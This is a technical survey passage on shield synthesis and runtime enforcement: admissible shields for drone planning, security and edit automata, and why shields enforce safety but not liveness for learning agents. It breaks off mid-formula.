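Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields*, a paper first presented in 2016, found the same problem in mission planning for drones. A human operator gives orders such as "monitor this location", and a planning program turns them into a sequence of waypoints on a map of 15. The shield checks each waypoint before it reaches the autopilot. There are six rules:

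- The drone flies only between directly connected waypoints.
- It does not stay where communication is poor.
- It leaves a restricted zone within two steps.
- It visits locations on an adversary's path at most once in any three steps.
- If a ground sensor reports a target, it visits a suitable waypoint within seven steps.
- When its battery is low, it reaches the landing site within ten steps.

Suppose the operator sends the drone to waypoint 12, which is in the restricted zone, and tells it to stay there:

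| Planner's command | Shield's command |
|---|---|
| fly to 12 | fly to 12 |
| stay at 12 | fly to 15 |
| fly to 13 | fly to 14 |
| fly to 12 | fly to 15 |

The planner's only error is the command to stay, which would break the two-step limit. The shield sends the drone to 15, but the planner continues as if it were still at 12. The drone cannot fly directly from 15 to 13, so the shield sends it to 14 on the way. By then the operator wants it back at 12, and the shield has to turn it around. If the orders keep changing like this, the drone never reaches the location the planner expects, so no $k$-stabilizing shield exists.

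An operator has no reason to behave like this on purpose. If the drone is at 14 and the planner orders it to stay at 13 for a while, the drone can fly to 13, which ends the deviation.

### Admissible shields

An admissible shield takes advantage of such opportunities. After an error, there are two cases:

- If the shield can force the deviation to end within some number of steps, whatever inputs and outputs follow, it does so within the smallest such number.
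- If it cannot, it chooses corrections that let the deviation end as soon as possible for at least one future course of inputs and outputs.

The name comes from game theory. Let $\mathrm{dist}(g, \rho_e, \rho_s)$ be the number of steps from game state $g$ until recovery, if the opponent plays strategy $\rho_e$ and the shield plays $\rho_s$. It is infinite if recovery never comes. A strategy $\rho_s'$ dominates $\rho_s$ if

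$$\mathrm{dist}(g, \rho_e, \rho_s') \leq \mathrm{dist}(g, \rho_e, \rho_s) \quad \text{for all } g \text{ and } \rho_e,$$

and the inequality is strict for at least one $g$ and $\rho_e$. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. The shield may still deviate forever if the operator is unlucky or uncooperative, but no other shield would do at least as well in every case and better in some.

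The admissible shields of Humphrey and colleagues have no fail-safe mode, so they can still recover if another error occurs during recovery.

### How a Büchi game yields them

In a Büchi game, a player wins if the play visits a given set of accepting states infinitely often. Humphrey and colleagues use one to express that no recovery may last forever:

1. Build the violation monitor as before, but replace the counter up to $k$ with a marker for "recovering". An error sets the marker, and the shield has an extra output with which it can end the recovery.
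2. Add the deviation monitor and the safety automaton, and solve the safety game. The shield must keep the corrected outputs safe and may deviate only while it is recovering. Keep the maximally permissive strategy.
3. In the game that remains, make the states in which recovery is over accepting. Compute the states from which the shield can force infinitely many visits to them, and fix a winning strategy there.
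4. In all other states, let the shield choose the inputs and the design's outputs as well. Find the quickest way to end the recovery, and keep only the shield's part of it.

If a $k$-stabilizing shield exists, the first three steps produce one with the smallest possible $k$. The length of its recoveries has a fixed bound because the algorithm computes a memoryless strategy on a finite graph. The Büchi condition alone would also allow recoveries that take 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on, but a shield would need unlimited memory to track how long the next recovery should be. The number of layers in the attractor of the accepting states gives the bound.

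The Büchi game also determines whether any $k$ works, which the search for $k$ cannot always do. If the shield loses the safety game for $k = 10$, it might win for $k = 11$ or for no $k$ at all. The search had left this question open for three combinations of arbiter rules, which exceeded an hour in 2015. In 2017, Bloem and colleagues found that none of the three has a $k$-stabilizing shield. Synthesizing admissible shields for them took between 45 seconds and about 7 minutes with a fail-safe mode, and up to 13 minutes without it.

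If the safety automaton has $|Q|$ states, the game of Humphrey and colleagues has at most

$$(2 \cdot 2^{|Q|} + |Q|) \cdot 2 \cdot |Q|$$

states. The exponential factor comes from the sets in the violation monitor. For 16 states the bound is about 4.2 million, and for 115 states it is about $10^{37}$. The actual games must have been far smaller, because synthesis finished within minutes on a laptop processor:

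| Waypoints | Rules | Automaton states | Steps to recover with cooperation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | connections | 9 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| 15 | connections | 16 | 5 | 12 s |
| 15 | connections, communication, restricted zone, adversary | 23 | 5 | 28 s |
| 15 | connections, communication, restricted zone, one ground sensor | 100 | 6 | 307 s |
| 15 | connections, battery | 115 | 7 | 690 s |
| 31 | connections | 32 | 6 | 122 s |

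No reported run combines all six rules, which would require a much larger automaton. The results also give only the best case for recovery and don't measure how often real operators cooperate by accident.

### Shields for real-valued signals

Shields can handle rules about numbers by replacing each comparison with a bit. *Shield Synthesis for Real* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses a car engine to show how this can go wrong. The rules require the relative error $\mu$ in the engine's air-to-fuel ratio to satisfy $|\mu| < 0.2$ in power mode and $|\mu| < 0.02$ after the engine has returned to normal mode. If we replace these comparisons with bits $B_1$ and $B_2$, we can synthesize an ordinary shield from them.

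Suppose the engine is in normal mode and both bits are false. The shield has to make $B_2$ true, and it leaves $B_1$ false to change as few bits as possible. But no number has an absolute value that is both below 0.02 and at least 0.2, so this correction is impossible in reality.

Wu and colleagues add two automata to the game to prevent this. A feasibility automaton makes the shield lose if the shield outputs a combination of bits that no numbers satisfy. A relaxation automaton makes the shield win if the shield receives impossible inputs, such as time running backwards. Engineers can add other physical laws to the relaxation automaton, which then serves as an abstraction.

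Many numbers can fit the corrected bits. Any value between −0.2 and 0.2 satisfies the rule for power mode, but a signal that jumps around within this range could disturb other components. The shield therefore looks for the value $x_t$ that minimizes

$$\left| x_t - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{t-i} \right|,$$

the distance from the average of the last $N$ values. It first predicts a value from the recent trend and checks it against the rule. Only if the prediction fails does it call a constraint solver.

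Wu and colleagues tested 13 sets of rules from seven applications, including cruise control, drones and blood sugar control. Synthesis took at most 1.15 seconds. The shields needed less than half a millisecond for a correction and less than a microsecond when there was nothing to correct. In a driving simulation, the researchers made a car wrongly accelerate as it approached an intersection. It would have hit another car, but the shield made it stop and let the other car pass.

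In the engine simulation, the shield kept $\mu$ within its limits throughout. But $\mu$ only measures the engine's behavior, so changing its value protects the components that use the signal without correcting the air-fuel mixture.

### Other measures of deviation

There are now several ways to measure how much a shield deviates:

| Measure | What the shield keeps small | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
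| Number of steps | time until the design's outputs pass through again | ignores the size of each change |
| Hamming distance | number of bits changed in a step | can lead to more corrections later, or to impossible numbers |
| Smoothness | jumps in a real-valued signal | ignores how far the correction is from the design's output |
| Edit distance | insertions, deletions and replacements in the whole output | requires a buffer, so corrections come late |

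Wu and colleagues rule out edit distance for their shields because the known method must store the entire output first. They also describe an earlier shield for bursts of errors, which keeps minimizing deviations where the original $k$-stabilizing shield would enter its fail-safe mode.

### Comparison with the shield for a learning agent

All the shields for discrete outputs and actions step in at the same point, when the next output or action would leave the winning region. But they rely on different assumptions:

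| | $k$-stabilizing shield | Admissible shield | Shield for a learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes | no second error during recovery, in the original version | cooperation where recovery cannot be forced | sound abstraction and correct labels |
| Minimizes | longest deviation after an error | longest deviation if it has a limit, otherwise the shortest possible one | set of blocked actions |
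| Guarantees | rule holds for all inputs; at most $k$ steps of deviation per error | rule holds for all inputs; recovery wherever the shield can force it | rule holds in every environment that the abstraction covers |

The hardware shields enforce their rules even if these assumptions about errors and cooperation fail, and lose only the limits on deviation. However, fewer rules have a shield because there is no environment model. The traffic-light rules can be enforced without a model because they concern only the lights, which the shield controls. The level of the 100-litre water tank also depends on the environment, so the tank has no shield without its abstraction.

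A shield for a learning agent needs no recovery period, because the agent reads the current state at every step and chooses its next action from there. If the drone's planner also read the drone's position at every step, it would plan its next command from waypoint 15, and the deviation would end immediately.

For the same drone mission, Bloem and colleagues in 2017 placed a preemptive shield before the human operator, who then chose from a list of safe waypoints. The shield also explained each blocked waypoint by finding a minimal set of rules that forbids it. Because the operator can't choose an unsafe waypoint, the shield has no errors to interpret and no sets of possible states to track. For the connection and battery rules, synthesis took 1.6 seconds including the explanations, compared with 690 seconds for the admissible shield on a slower computer. However, this method requires whatever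 is being shielded to choose from the list, which a finished chip design can't do.

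## What runtime enforcement can enforce, from security automata to edit automata

Shields are a form of runtime enforcement, the computer security term for watching a running system and stepping in before it breaks a rule. Which rules a mechanism can enforce depends on whether it may stop the system, drop or add actions, or hold actions back until it has seen more.

### A monitor that can only halt

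*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that check each step a program is about to take and stop the program if that step would violate a policy. Firewalls and file access controls in operating systems work this way. The monitor does not analyse the program's code, so it cannot predict later steps.

Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ mean that the monitor accepts the execution $\sigma$, which may be finite or infinite. Schneider's argument has three premises:

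1. The monitor judges each execution on its own, because it sees only the current one. A program therefore satisfies the policy exactly if $\hat P$ holds for each of its executions.
2. A rejected finite execution stays rejected. If $\hat P(\tau)$ is false, then $\hat P(\tau\sigma)$ is false for every continuation $\sigma$. The program might end after $\tau$, so the monitor cannot let $\tau$ happen in the hope that later steps will put things right.
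3. Every rejection comes after finitely many steps. If $\hat P(\sigma)$ is false, then $\hat P$ is false for some finite prefix of $\sigma$.

If an execution violates the policy, the monitor rejects one of its finite prefixes (premise 3), and every continuation of that prefix also violates the policy (premise 2). Every violating execution therefore has a bad prefix, so the policy is a safety property.

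Premise 1 excludes the policy that no information flows from a variable $x$ to a variable $y$, because whether $y$ reveals anything about $x$ in one execution depends on the values $y$ takes in other executions. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. Premise 2 excludes the policy that a customer who has paid eventually receives a service. An execution that ends right after the payment violates this policy, but would satisfy it if it continued until the customer received the service. A monitor can stop the provider from doing anything other than serving the customer after the payment, but it can't stop the provider from shutting down without providing the service.

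Schneider describes such policies with security automata. The automaton for the file rule has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending a message. A security automaton is a safety automaton without the error state, except that Schneider allows infinitely many states. A rule that a variable must always equal the sum of its earlier values needs infinitely many, because the sum can grow without limit.

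However, a monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce every safety property. One example is the requirement that nobody wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation can be recognized after a finite time, but stopping the program can't prevent a violation, since time continues to pass. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, stopping the program is enough to enforce it.

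Two halting monitors can always run together and enforce both policies, because neither policy forbids stopping. The separate shields for the 7-litre water tank could conflict because a controller cannot stop the water, so each shield must always allow some valve setting.

### What a monitor can compute

A monitor also has to decide in finite time whether the next step is a violation. Suppose we number all computer programs and forbid printing the number of any program that halts. This is a safety property, since a single forbidden number is enough to break the rule. But the monitor would have to solve the halting problem before letting a number through, and no algorithm can do that.

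*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) refines the earlier account by relating enforcement to computability theory. The relevant class for halting monitors is the co-recursively enumerable policies. A policy is in this class if some algorithm eventually detects every program that violates it, though the algorithm may run forever on a program that complies. A working monitor provides such an algorithm, because we can run the program on more and more inputs and wait for the monitor to intervene.

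Detecting a violation eventually is not always enough to prevent it. Suppose a policy forbids printing the number of any program that halts. An algorithm can check a printed number by running the program with that number, but by the time the program halts, the number has already been printed. A shield avoids this problem because its automaton and abstraction are finite, so it can look up every decision in a table.

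### Dropping and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat the monitor as a machine that transforms a stream of actions. They distinguish four kinds:

| Mechanism | What it can do when the program proposes an action |
|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | pass the action on or stop the program |
| Suppression automaton | also drop the action and let the program continue |
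| Insertion automaton | pass the action on, stop the program, or add actions of its own |
| Edit automaton | all of the above |

A truncation automaton is Schneider's halting monitor. Suppose a program must write a log entry before each deletion, but it tries to delete a file without writing one. A truncation automaton stops the program, a suppression automaton can drop the deletion, and an insertion automaton can add the missing entry.

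Such mechanisms must be sound and transparent. A sound mechanism's output always satisfies the policy. A transparent mechanism leaves the program's actions unchanged if they already satisfy the policy, though some definitions also allow it to output equivalent actions. Without transparency, a monitor could enforce most policies by never letting the program do anything, like the traffic-light shield that keeps both lights red.

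Suppose the monitor also has to pass on each action of an acceptable execution before it sees the next one. Then even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties:

- Every finite prefix of an acceptable execution must be acceptable, because the monitor has already passed it on unchanged and the program may end there.
- If every finite prefix of an infinite execution is acceptable, the monitor passes on the whole execution, so soundness requires that this execution be acceptable too.

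These two conditions give Schneider's premises 2 and 3. Editing therefore goes beyond safety only if the monitor can wait.

### Holding back a transaction

Suppose a banking program makes transfers one at a time. A "debit" takes money out of one account, and a later "credit" pays it into another. The program can view a balance at any time. Debits and credits must alternate, starting with a debit, and every debit must eventually be followed by its credit. A finite trace is therefore acceptable only if it contains no debit without a matching credit.

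This is not a safety property, because the trace "debit" is unacceptable but "debit, credit" is fine, which contradicts premise 2. A program that makes a debit and then views balances forever also breaks the rule without producing a bad prefix. A halting monitor must either forbid all debits or risk letting the program end halfway through a transfer.

An edit automaton can suppress the debit, remember it, and insert it once the credit arrives:

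| Program | Monitor's output | Actions in the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| view | view | none |
| debit | nothing | debit |
| view | nothing | debit, view |
| credit | debit, view, credit | none |
| debit | nothing | debit |
| program ends | nothing | debit |

The last debit never takes effect, so the output contains only complete transfers. If the program completes every transfer, all its actions eventually appear in the output in their original order.

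### Infinite renewal

The rules that this method can enforce are the infinite renewal properties. A property belongs to this class if, for every infinite trace $\sigma$,

$$\hat P(\sigma) \iff \hat P(\tau) \text{ for infinitely many finite prefixes } \tau \text{ of } \sigma.$$

The monitor can empty its buffer at each acceptable prefix. If there are infinitely many such prefixes, it eventually outputs every action. If there are only finitely many, its output is the longest acceptable prefix. The monitor also needs an algorithm that decides whether a finite trace is acceptable, and the empty trace must be acceptable because the program may do nothing.

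Edit automata can enforce slightly more than this class in one unusual case. If a trace has only one acceptable infinite continuation and the monitor can compute it, the monitor can output that continuation itself.

Every safety property in Schneider's sense is an infinite renewal property, because all prefixes of an acceptable trace are acceptable, and a violating trace has no acceptable prefixes after its first bad one. The transfer rule is also an infinite renewal property, but it would not be if transfers could overlap. A program could then always start the next transfer before completing the last one. Every debit would eventually get its credit, but one debit would always be open, so the monitor would never release anything.

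*What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2012), by Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, places enforcement in the safety-progress classification, which sorts properties by how many prefixes of an infinite trace have to be good:

| Class | Good prefixes required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | the program never deletes a file |
| Guarantee | at least one | the program makes a backup at some point |
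| Response | infinitely many | the program makes backups again and again |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | the program raises only finitely many alarms |

Response has the same condition as infinite renewal. A monitor that only reports violations can never reach a verdict on the response rule in the table, because no finite trace proves or refutes it. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding back all other actions until the next backup.

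Waiting does not help with the alarm rule, however we choose the good prefixes. Suppose some choice made the rule an infinite renewal property. A program that never raises an alarm is acceptable, so its trace has a good prefix. If the program instead raises an alarm after that prefix and then stays quiet, it must reach another good prefix, because a trace with finitely many alarms is also acceptable. Repeating this forever gives a trace with infinitely many good prefixes, which makes it acceptable, and infinitely many alarms, which the rule forbids.

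### Why a shield cannot wait

The banking example works only if the program continues without the result of its debit. If the program waits for confirmation of the debit before making the credit, the transfer never happens, because the monitor withholds the debit until the program makes the credit.

The same problem arises in almost any physical system. If a monitor on the cliff road holds back the command to brake, the car continues at its current speed. Withholding the command is in effect the action "hold", and releasing it later doesn't have the same effect as releasing it on time. The monitor also can't edit the environment's moves by removing a gust of wind or adding a litre of water to the tank. The next label depends on the action the system actually executed.

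For reactive hardware, Bloem and colleagues reject halting, buffering, and editing that adds or removes time steps. A shield can still replace an output, which amounts to suppressing one action and inserting another in the same step.

Schneider also considered replacing a forbidden step instead of stopping the program. He noted that a monitor that must always let the program continue can enforce fewer policies. For example, suppose a policy limits how many steps a user can wait for a resource. If a user has waited the maximum number of steps and the program cannot provide the resource, any further step violates the policy. A halting monitor can stop the program there, but a shield must let it continue, so it has to keep the game from reaching such positions from the start.

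### Actions a monitor can only observe

The clock that a monitor cannot stop is one example of a more general limit. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, divide actions into controllable ones, which a monitor can prevent by stopping the system, and only-observable ones, which it can see but not prevent. Supervisory control makes a similar distinction between events. Their examples include two policies:

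- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

Failures and clock ticks are only observable, while the other actions are controllable. Both policies are safety properties, but only the login policy is enforceable, because the monitor can wait for enough ticks before it permits a login. The delivery policy still allows a request followed by three ticks, but a fourth tick violates it, and the monitor cannot prevent that tick.

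Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. Every violating trace has a bad prefix that does not end in an only-observable action.
2. An algorithm can decide whether a finite trace still has an acceptable continuation.
3. The empty trace is acceptable.

These conditions refer to a given set of possible traces, which plays a role similar to that of a shield's abstraction. In the examples, this set expresses the assumption that time never stops. The conditions are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's argument gave only necessary ones.

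Testing whether a policy is enforceable is PSPACE-complete when the policy is given as a finite automaton or an LTL formula. If the formula includes numerical time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can require exponential memory. The problem is undecidable for policies given as pushdown automata, which add an unlimited stack to a finite automaton.

Whether the delivery policy is enforceable also depends on transparency. A shield that could refuse requests but not make deliveries would refuse every request, because it could not guarantee a delivery afterwards. It would be sound but not transparent, since some of those requests would have led to a delivery in time. If the shield could make deliveries itself, it could allow requests and replace the agent's action with a delivery just before the deadline.

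### What a shield can enforce

If the abstraction is sound and the labels are correct, a shield can enforce a safety property exactly when the agent wins the safety game from the initial state.

If the rule is not a safety property, some violating trace has no bad prefix, so every prefix of it can still be extended to an acceptable trace. A transparent shield would therefore have to let each step through, and with them the whole violation.

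But shields are usually not transparent in this strict sense. The shield for the 100-litre tank forbids closing an open valve at level 3, even though the level might not fall. Minimal interference is a weaker requirement, because it lets the shield intervene as soon as the rule can no longer be guaranteed.

This weaker demand also covers some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent may unlock a door only if a guard arrives later, and the agent can't summon the guard. Unlocking the door never creates a bad prefix, because the guard may still come. But the agent can't guarantee the guard's arrival, so the shield keeps the door locked. Basin and colleagues mention that Ehlers and Finkbeiner generalized safety in 2011 by separating a system's inputs from its outputs in this way. Testing for this kind of safety is EXPTIME-complete for automata and 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL formulas.

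Even here, the shield works by enforcing a safety property, that the door stays locked, which is stricter than the original rule. The agent can win the safety game for this property.

| Mechanism | Can stop the system | Can delay actions | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation automaton | yes | no | safety properties whose violations it can recognize and prevent in time |
| Edit automaton | yes | yes | infinite renewal properties, if the program can continue without results |
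| Shield | no | no | safety properties for which the agent wins the game |

### Enforcement between clock ticks

Some recent work allows short delays in physical systems, provided the system can do something safe in the meantime. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules as hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes with differential equations. Earlier methods for reactive systems with discrete clocks could edit actions only at clock ticks, but the paper's enforcer can also delay or insert an action between ticks.

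In their example, a faulty cruise controller sends commands once per second. The car must stay more than 10 metres behind another car, which drives at a constant 50 km/h. At the start the gap is 95 metres and the car drives at 36 km/h. The automaton permits acceleration only when the gap is at least 100 metres. The enforcer makes four changes:

| Time | Gap | Controller's command | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
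| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | accelerate | delays the command until 1.29 s |
| 5.22 s | 100 m | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 s | about 70 m | none | inserts "decelerate" |

During the delay, the enforcer outputs a "stutter" action, which lets the car continue as before. The gap grows by 3.9 metres per second, so it reaches 100 metres after 1.29 seconds. Unlike the banking monitor, the enforcer waits for the car's state to change, not for the controller's next command.

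The enforcer predicts the car's motion while the system runs, whereas a classic shield comes from a game that engineers solve in advance. Its automaton is much stricter than the 10-metre rule, since it already forbids acceleration at 79 metres. The prediction is easier because the car in front keeps a constant speed. In a safety game that car could brake at any moment, so the safe distance would depend on how hard both cars can brake.

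## Why shields enforce safety but not liveness

A shield can stop a delivery robot from dropping its parcel, but it cannot make the robot deliver the parcel. Delivery is a liveness property, and liveness properties have no bad prefixes for a safety automaton to detect.

### The decomposition theorem

Informally, a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines a property $P$ as a liveness property if every finite trace $\alpha$ has an infinite continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$, so a finite trace alone can never violate $P$. Its examples include that a program terminates, that every request is eventually served, and that a process makes progress infinitely often. In the last example, the "good thing" is an infinite collection of events.

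"Defining Liveness" contains a topological proof that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. There is also a short direct proof. Let $\bar P$ contain every trace whose finite prefixes can all be extended to traces in $P$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $P$. Let $L$ contain the traces in $P$ and all traces outside $\bar P$. Then $\bar P \cap L = P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite trace $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ can be extended to a trace in $P$, that trace is also in $L$. Otherwise, every infinite extension of $\alpha$ is outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$.

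- If $\alpha$ can be extended to a trace in $P$, that trace is also in $L$.
- If not, every continuation of $\alpha$ lies outside $\bar P$ and is therefore in $L$.

The split is not unique. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, as long as at least two states are possible. For example, "never hit a wall" follows from these two rules together:

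- Never hit a wall, or eventually wait forever.
- Never hit a wall, or eventually drive forever.

Neither rule has a bad prefix, because a robot that has hit a wall can still satisfy either one, by waiting forever or by driving forever. It cannot do both, so together the rules forbid hitting a wall. Engineers who extract the safety part of each requirement separately can therefore miss a safety rule that follows only from the requirements combined.

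### What a shield keeps of a formula

The rule for the delivery robot is $\mathit{holding}\;U\;\mathit{delivered}$. The robot must hold the parcel until it has delivered it, and it must deliver it at some point. The formula splits into

$$\underbrace{\mathit{delivered}\;R\;(\mathit{holding} \lor \mathit{delivered})}_{\text{safety}} \;\land\; \underbrace{F\,\mathit{delivered}}_{\text{liveness}}.$$

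A shield enforces the safety part by blocking release anywhere except at the destination, but it does not enforce the liveness part. If engineers translate the whole formula into a safety automaton without first testing whether it is a safety property, they get the automaton for only the safety part, with no warning that the liveness part is missing.

A robot that waits forever, such as one that stands in a corridor holding its parcel, obeys every safety shield that permits waiting. Blocking the action "wait" does not help, because the robot can drive back and forth between two cells instead. A shielded agent's incentive to reach its goal comes only from the reward.

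### Why no strategy is maximally permissive

A shield that allows every action that some winning strategy allows can enforce safety, but it fails to enforce liveness even in a game with two states, "corridor" and "goal". In "corridor", the robot can wait, which keeps it there, or leave, which takes it to "goal". The robot wins if it reaches "goal".

Let $\sigma_k$ be the strategy that allows the robot to wait or leave for its first $k$ steps and then allows only leaving. Each $\sigma_k$ is winning, because the robot arrives after at most $k + 1$ steps. A maximally permissive winning strategy would have to subsume every $\sigma_k$ and therefore allow waiting after any number of waits. It would then allow the play in which the robot waits forever, which is losing, so no such strategy exists.

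This cannot happen in a safety game. A losing play leaves the safe states after finitely many steps, so any strategy that allows the play also allows a losing finite history, which no winning strategy does. In the corridor, by contrast, no finite part of the losing play is itself losing.

Minimal interference is impossible for the same reason, since for every $k$, a shield based on $\sigma_{k+1}$ interferes less than one based on $\sigma_k$. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz aimed instead for a weaker property, that a strategy allows everything that any memoryless winning strategy allows. The only memoryless winning strategy in the corridor is to leave at once, so a strategy with this property need not let the robot wait at all.

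### Setting a deadline

A time limit turns a liveness goal into a safety property, because a trace becomes bad once the time runs out with the goal unmet. Könighofer and colleagues give the examples of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes and a system that must answer every request within five time units. For each fixed deadline that the agent can meet, a maximally permissive strategy exists.

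If there are finitely many labels and actions, a safety rule can force arrival at the goal only by setting a deadline. Suppose a rule set no deadline, so that for every $n$ it allowed some trace that has not reached the goal after $n$ steps. The first $n$ steps of these traces, taken over all $n$, form an infinite tree in which each node has finitely many branches. By König's lemma, the tree contains an infinite path. Every prefix of this path begins an allowed trace, so the path has no bad prefix and the rule allows it, even though it never reaches the goal.

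Counting the steps requires a larger automaton. A drone that makes ten decisions per second makes 18,000 in 30 minutes, so on a grid of a million cells the product game has about 18 billion states. Five deliveries with separate deadlines of 60 steps need up to $61^5$ automaton states, or about 845 million.

For a single deadline, engineers can avoid most of this growth. For each state, they compute the smallest number of steps $d$ within which the agent can guarantee reaching the goal safely. The shield then stores one number per state and a countdown, and it allows an action only if every possible next state has a $d$ no larger than the number of steps left.

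Someone also has to choose the deadline. If a robot needs 10 steps and has 60, the shield lets it wait for 50 and then forces it along the fastest route. With a deadline of 9 steps, no shield exists. In some environments, every deadline is too short. If a door opens with probability 1/2 at each step, a robot waiting in front of it will eventually get through with probability 1. But for every $n$, the door may stay closed for $n$ steps, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will meet any deadline in the worst case.

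### Keeping the goal reachable

Könighofer and colleagues also describe a remedy that needs no deadline. The shield blocks only actions that would make the goal impossible to reach, such as flying on until too little battery remains to get to the destination. This approach resembles non-blockingness in supervisory control. It ensures the liveness property under certain assumptions, for example if the agent is $\varepsilon$-greedy. Such an agent picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise the action it rates highest, so it eventually tries every action the shield allows.

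Three conditions are enough to make this argument valid in a finite game:

1. From every state that the shield lets the agent enter, some path leads to the goal using only allowed actions. Blocking actions can cut off paths, so engineers have to search for paths and block actions repeatedly until nothing changes.
2. At every step, the agent picks each allowed action with a probability of at least $p > 0$, whatever has happened before.
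3. The environment produces each possible outcome of an action with a probability of at least $q > 0$, whatever has happened before.

If the game has $N$ states, the shortest path to the goal has fewer than $N$ steps. The agent therefore reaches the goal within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $(pq)^N$. The probability that it fails in $m$ such periods in a row is at most $(1 - (pq)^N)^m$, which approaches zero as $m$ grows, so the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

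However, reaching the goal may take an extremely long time. Suppose a robot can drive forwards or backwards in a corridor, and rates "backwards" highest because its charger is at that end. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it drives forwards in 5% of its steps. It needs 2.9 million steps on average to get from the charger to a goal five cells away, and about seven trillion to get to one ten cells away.

Condition 2 also fails if engineers reduce $\varepsilon$ towards zero during training, as they often do. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 1/t$ at step $t$ and that the goal is two cells from the charger. The robot still tries both actions infinitely often, but it has to drive forwards twice in a row to reach the goal. The probability that it does so at steps $t$ and $t+1$ is $\frac{1}{4t(t+1)}$. These probabilities add up to $1/4$ over all $t$, so the probability that the robot never arrives is at least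 $3/4$.

Trying everything infinitely often is therefore not enough. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) gives a deterministic example in which a robot alternates at each step between two policies, one for each of its two objectives. From one starting point, it moves back and forth between two states forever and meets neither objective, although each policy is in control infinitely often. Choosing randomly between the policies at each step satisfies a stronger fairness condition.

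### A door that defeats an exploring agent

Condition 3 excludes an adversarial environment. Suppose a robot has to get through a door. It starts in the middle of the room, and at each step it can stay still or move between the middle and the door. At the door, it can also try to go through, which works only if the door is open. After each of the robot's moves, the environment opens or closes the door.

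The door might be open the next time the robot reaches it, so the goal is always reachable and the shield blocks nothing. But the door can also close whenever the robot is next to it, like the hostile door in the vacuum robot example. The robot then tries every available action infinitely often but never gets through, however large $\varepsilon$ is. This behavior is consistent with the abstraction, which allows the door to be open or closed at any step.

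A stricter shield would remove the need for condition 3. It would keep the agent in states from which it can reach the goal whatever the environment does. In each of these states, at least one allowed action brings the agent closer to the goal against every reply, and an exploring agent picks it with probability at least $p$. The agent therefore reaches the goal within $N$ steps with probability at least $p^N$, provided that the environment's moves don't depend on the agent's future random choices. However, fewer systems have such a shield. The robot at the door, for example, has none unless engineers add an assumption about the door.

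### What a coarse grid does to liveness

Condition 3 can fail even without an adversary, because a sound abstraction may contain outcomes that never happen. In the earlier example, a point circles the origin at a constant distance. On a coarse grid, the model allows it to drift into the centre, so a goal there looks reachable, but the real point never gets any closer.

The stricter shield does not have this problem, because extra outcomes can only make it harder for the agent to force its way to the goal. But they can make it impossible, because the model can repeat a transition from a cell to itself, as with the bouncing ball. For example, a real car that moves 0.4 cell widths per step leaves its first cell after at most three steps, but the modelled car may stay there forever.

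The longer 2025 version of *Follow the STARs*, a paper on shields for liveness, concludes that engineers need abstractions that overapproximate behaviour for safety and underapproximate it for liveness. It leaves constructing them to future work.

### Stepping in when progress stalls

Trained agents often stop exploring, and the shield must then force some actions itself. Könighofer and colleagues explain that it is hard to decide when to intervene, because at any point the agent might be about to reach the goal on its own.

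If the agent has to keep returning to its goal, watching it for longer never establishes for certain whether it will. The monitor of Krishna and colleagues therefore outputs a number between 0 and 1 for how likely visits to a given set of states are to continue forever. The number converges to the right answer if the time between visits has an upper limit, even an unknown one, but it can be wrong at any particular moment.

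Another option, which Könighofer and colleagues mention, is to assign penalties to violations and to interference. Suppose each step of delay adds a penalty of 1, taking control adds $c$, and the shield waits $c$ steps before it takes control. If the agent arrives within those $c$ steps, the only penalty is for the delay, which is the minimum possible. Otherwise, the total is $2c$, whereas a shield that knew the future would have taken control at once, for a penalty of $c$. The total is therefore never more than twice the minimum, but the engineers have to choose the penalty for interference.

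### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the STARs*, present a shield that increases its pressure on the agent gradually. It covers all $\omega$-regular properties, the properties that finite automata on infinite traces can recognize, which include every LTL formula. The shield relies on a strategy template, which describes infinitely many winning strategies by three kinds of local condition:

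- The agent must never take an **unsafe** action.
- It may take a **co-live** action only finitely many times.
- A **live group** is a set of actions in certain states. If the agent visits those states infinitely often, it must take actions from the group infinitely often.

In the two-state game, one live group containing only "leave" is enough. The template allows the robot to wait at any given step but not forever, so it includes every $\sigma_k$. This is consistent with the argument against maximally permissive strategies, because a template does not list the allowed actions for each history. By contrast, the admissible shields of Humphrey and colleagues fix a single strategy wherever they can force recovery.

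The shield works with a trained policy that assigns a probability $\mu(a)$ to each action $a$. It counts how often the agent has taken each co-live action ($c_a$) and how often it has visited the states of each live group $H$ since it last took an action from the group ($c_H$). It then computes

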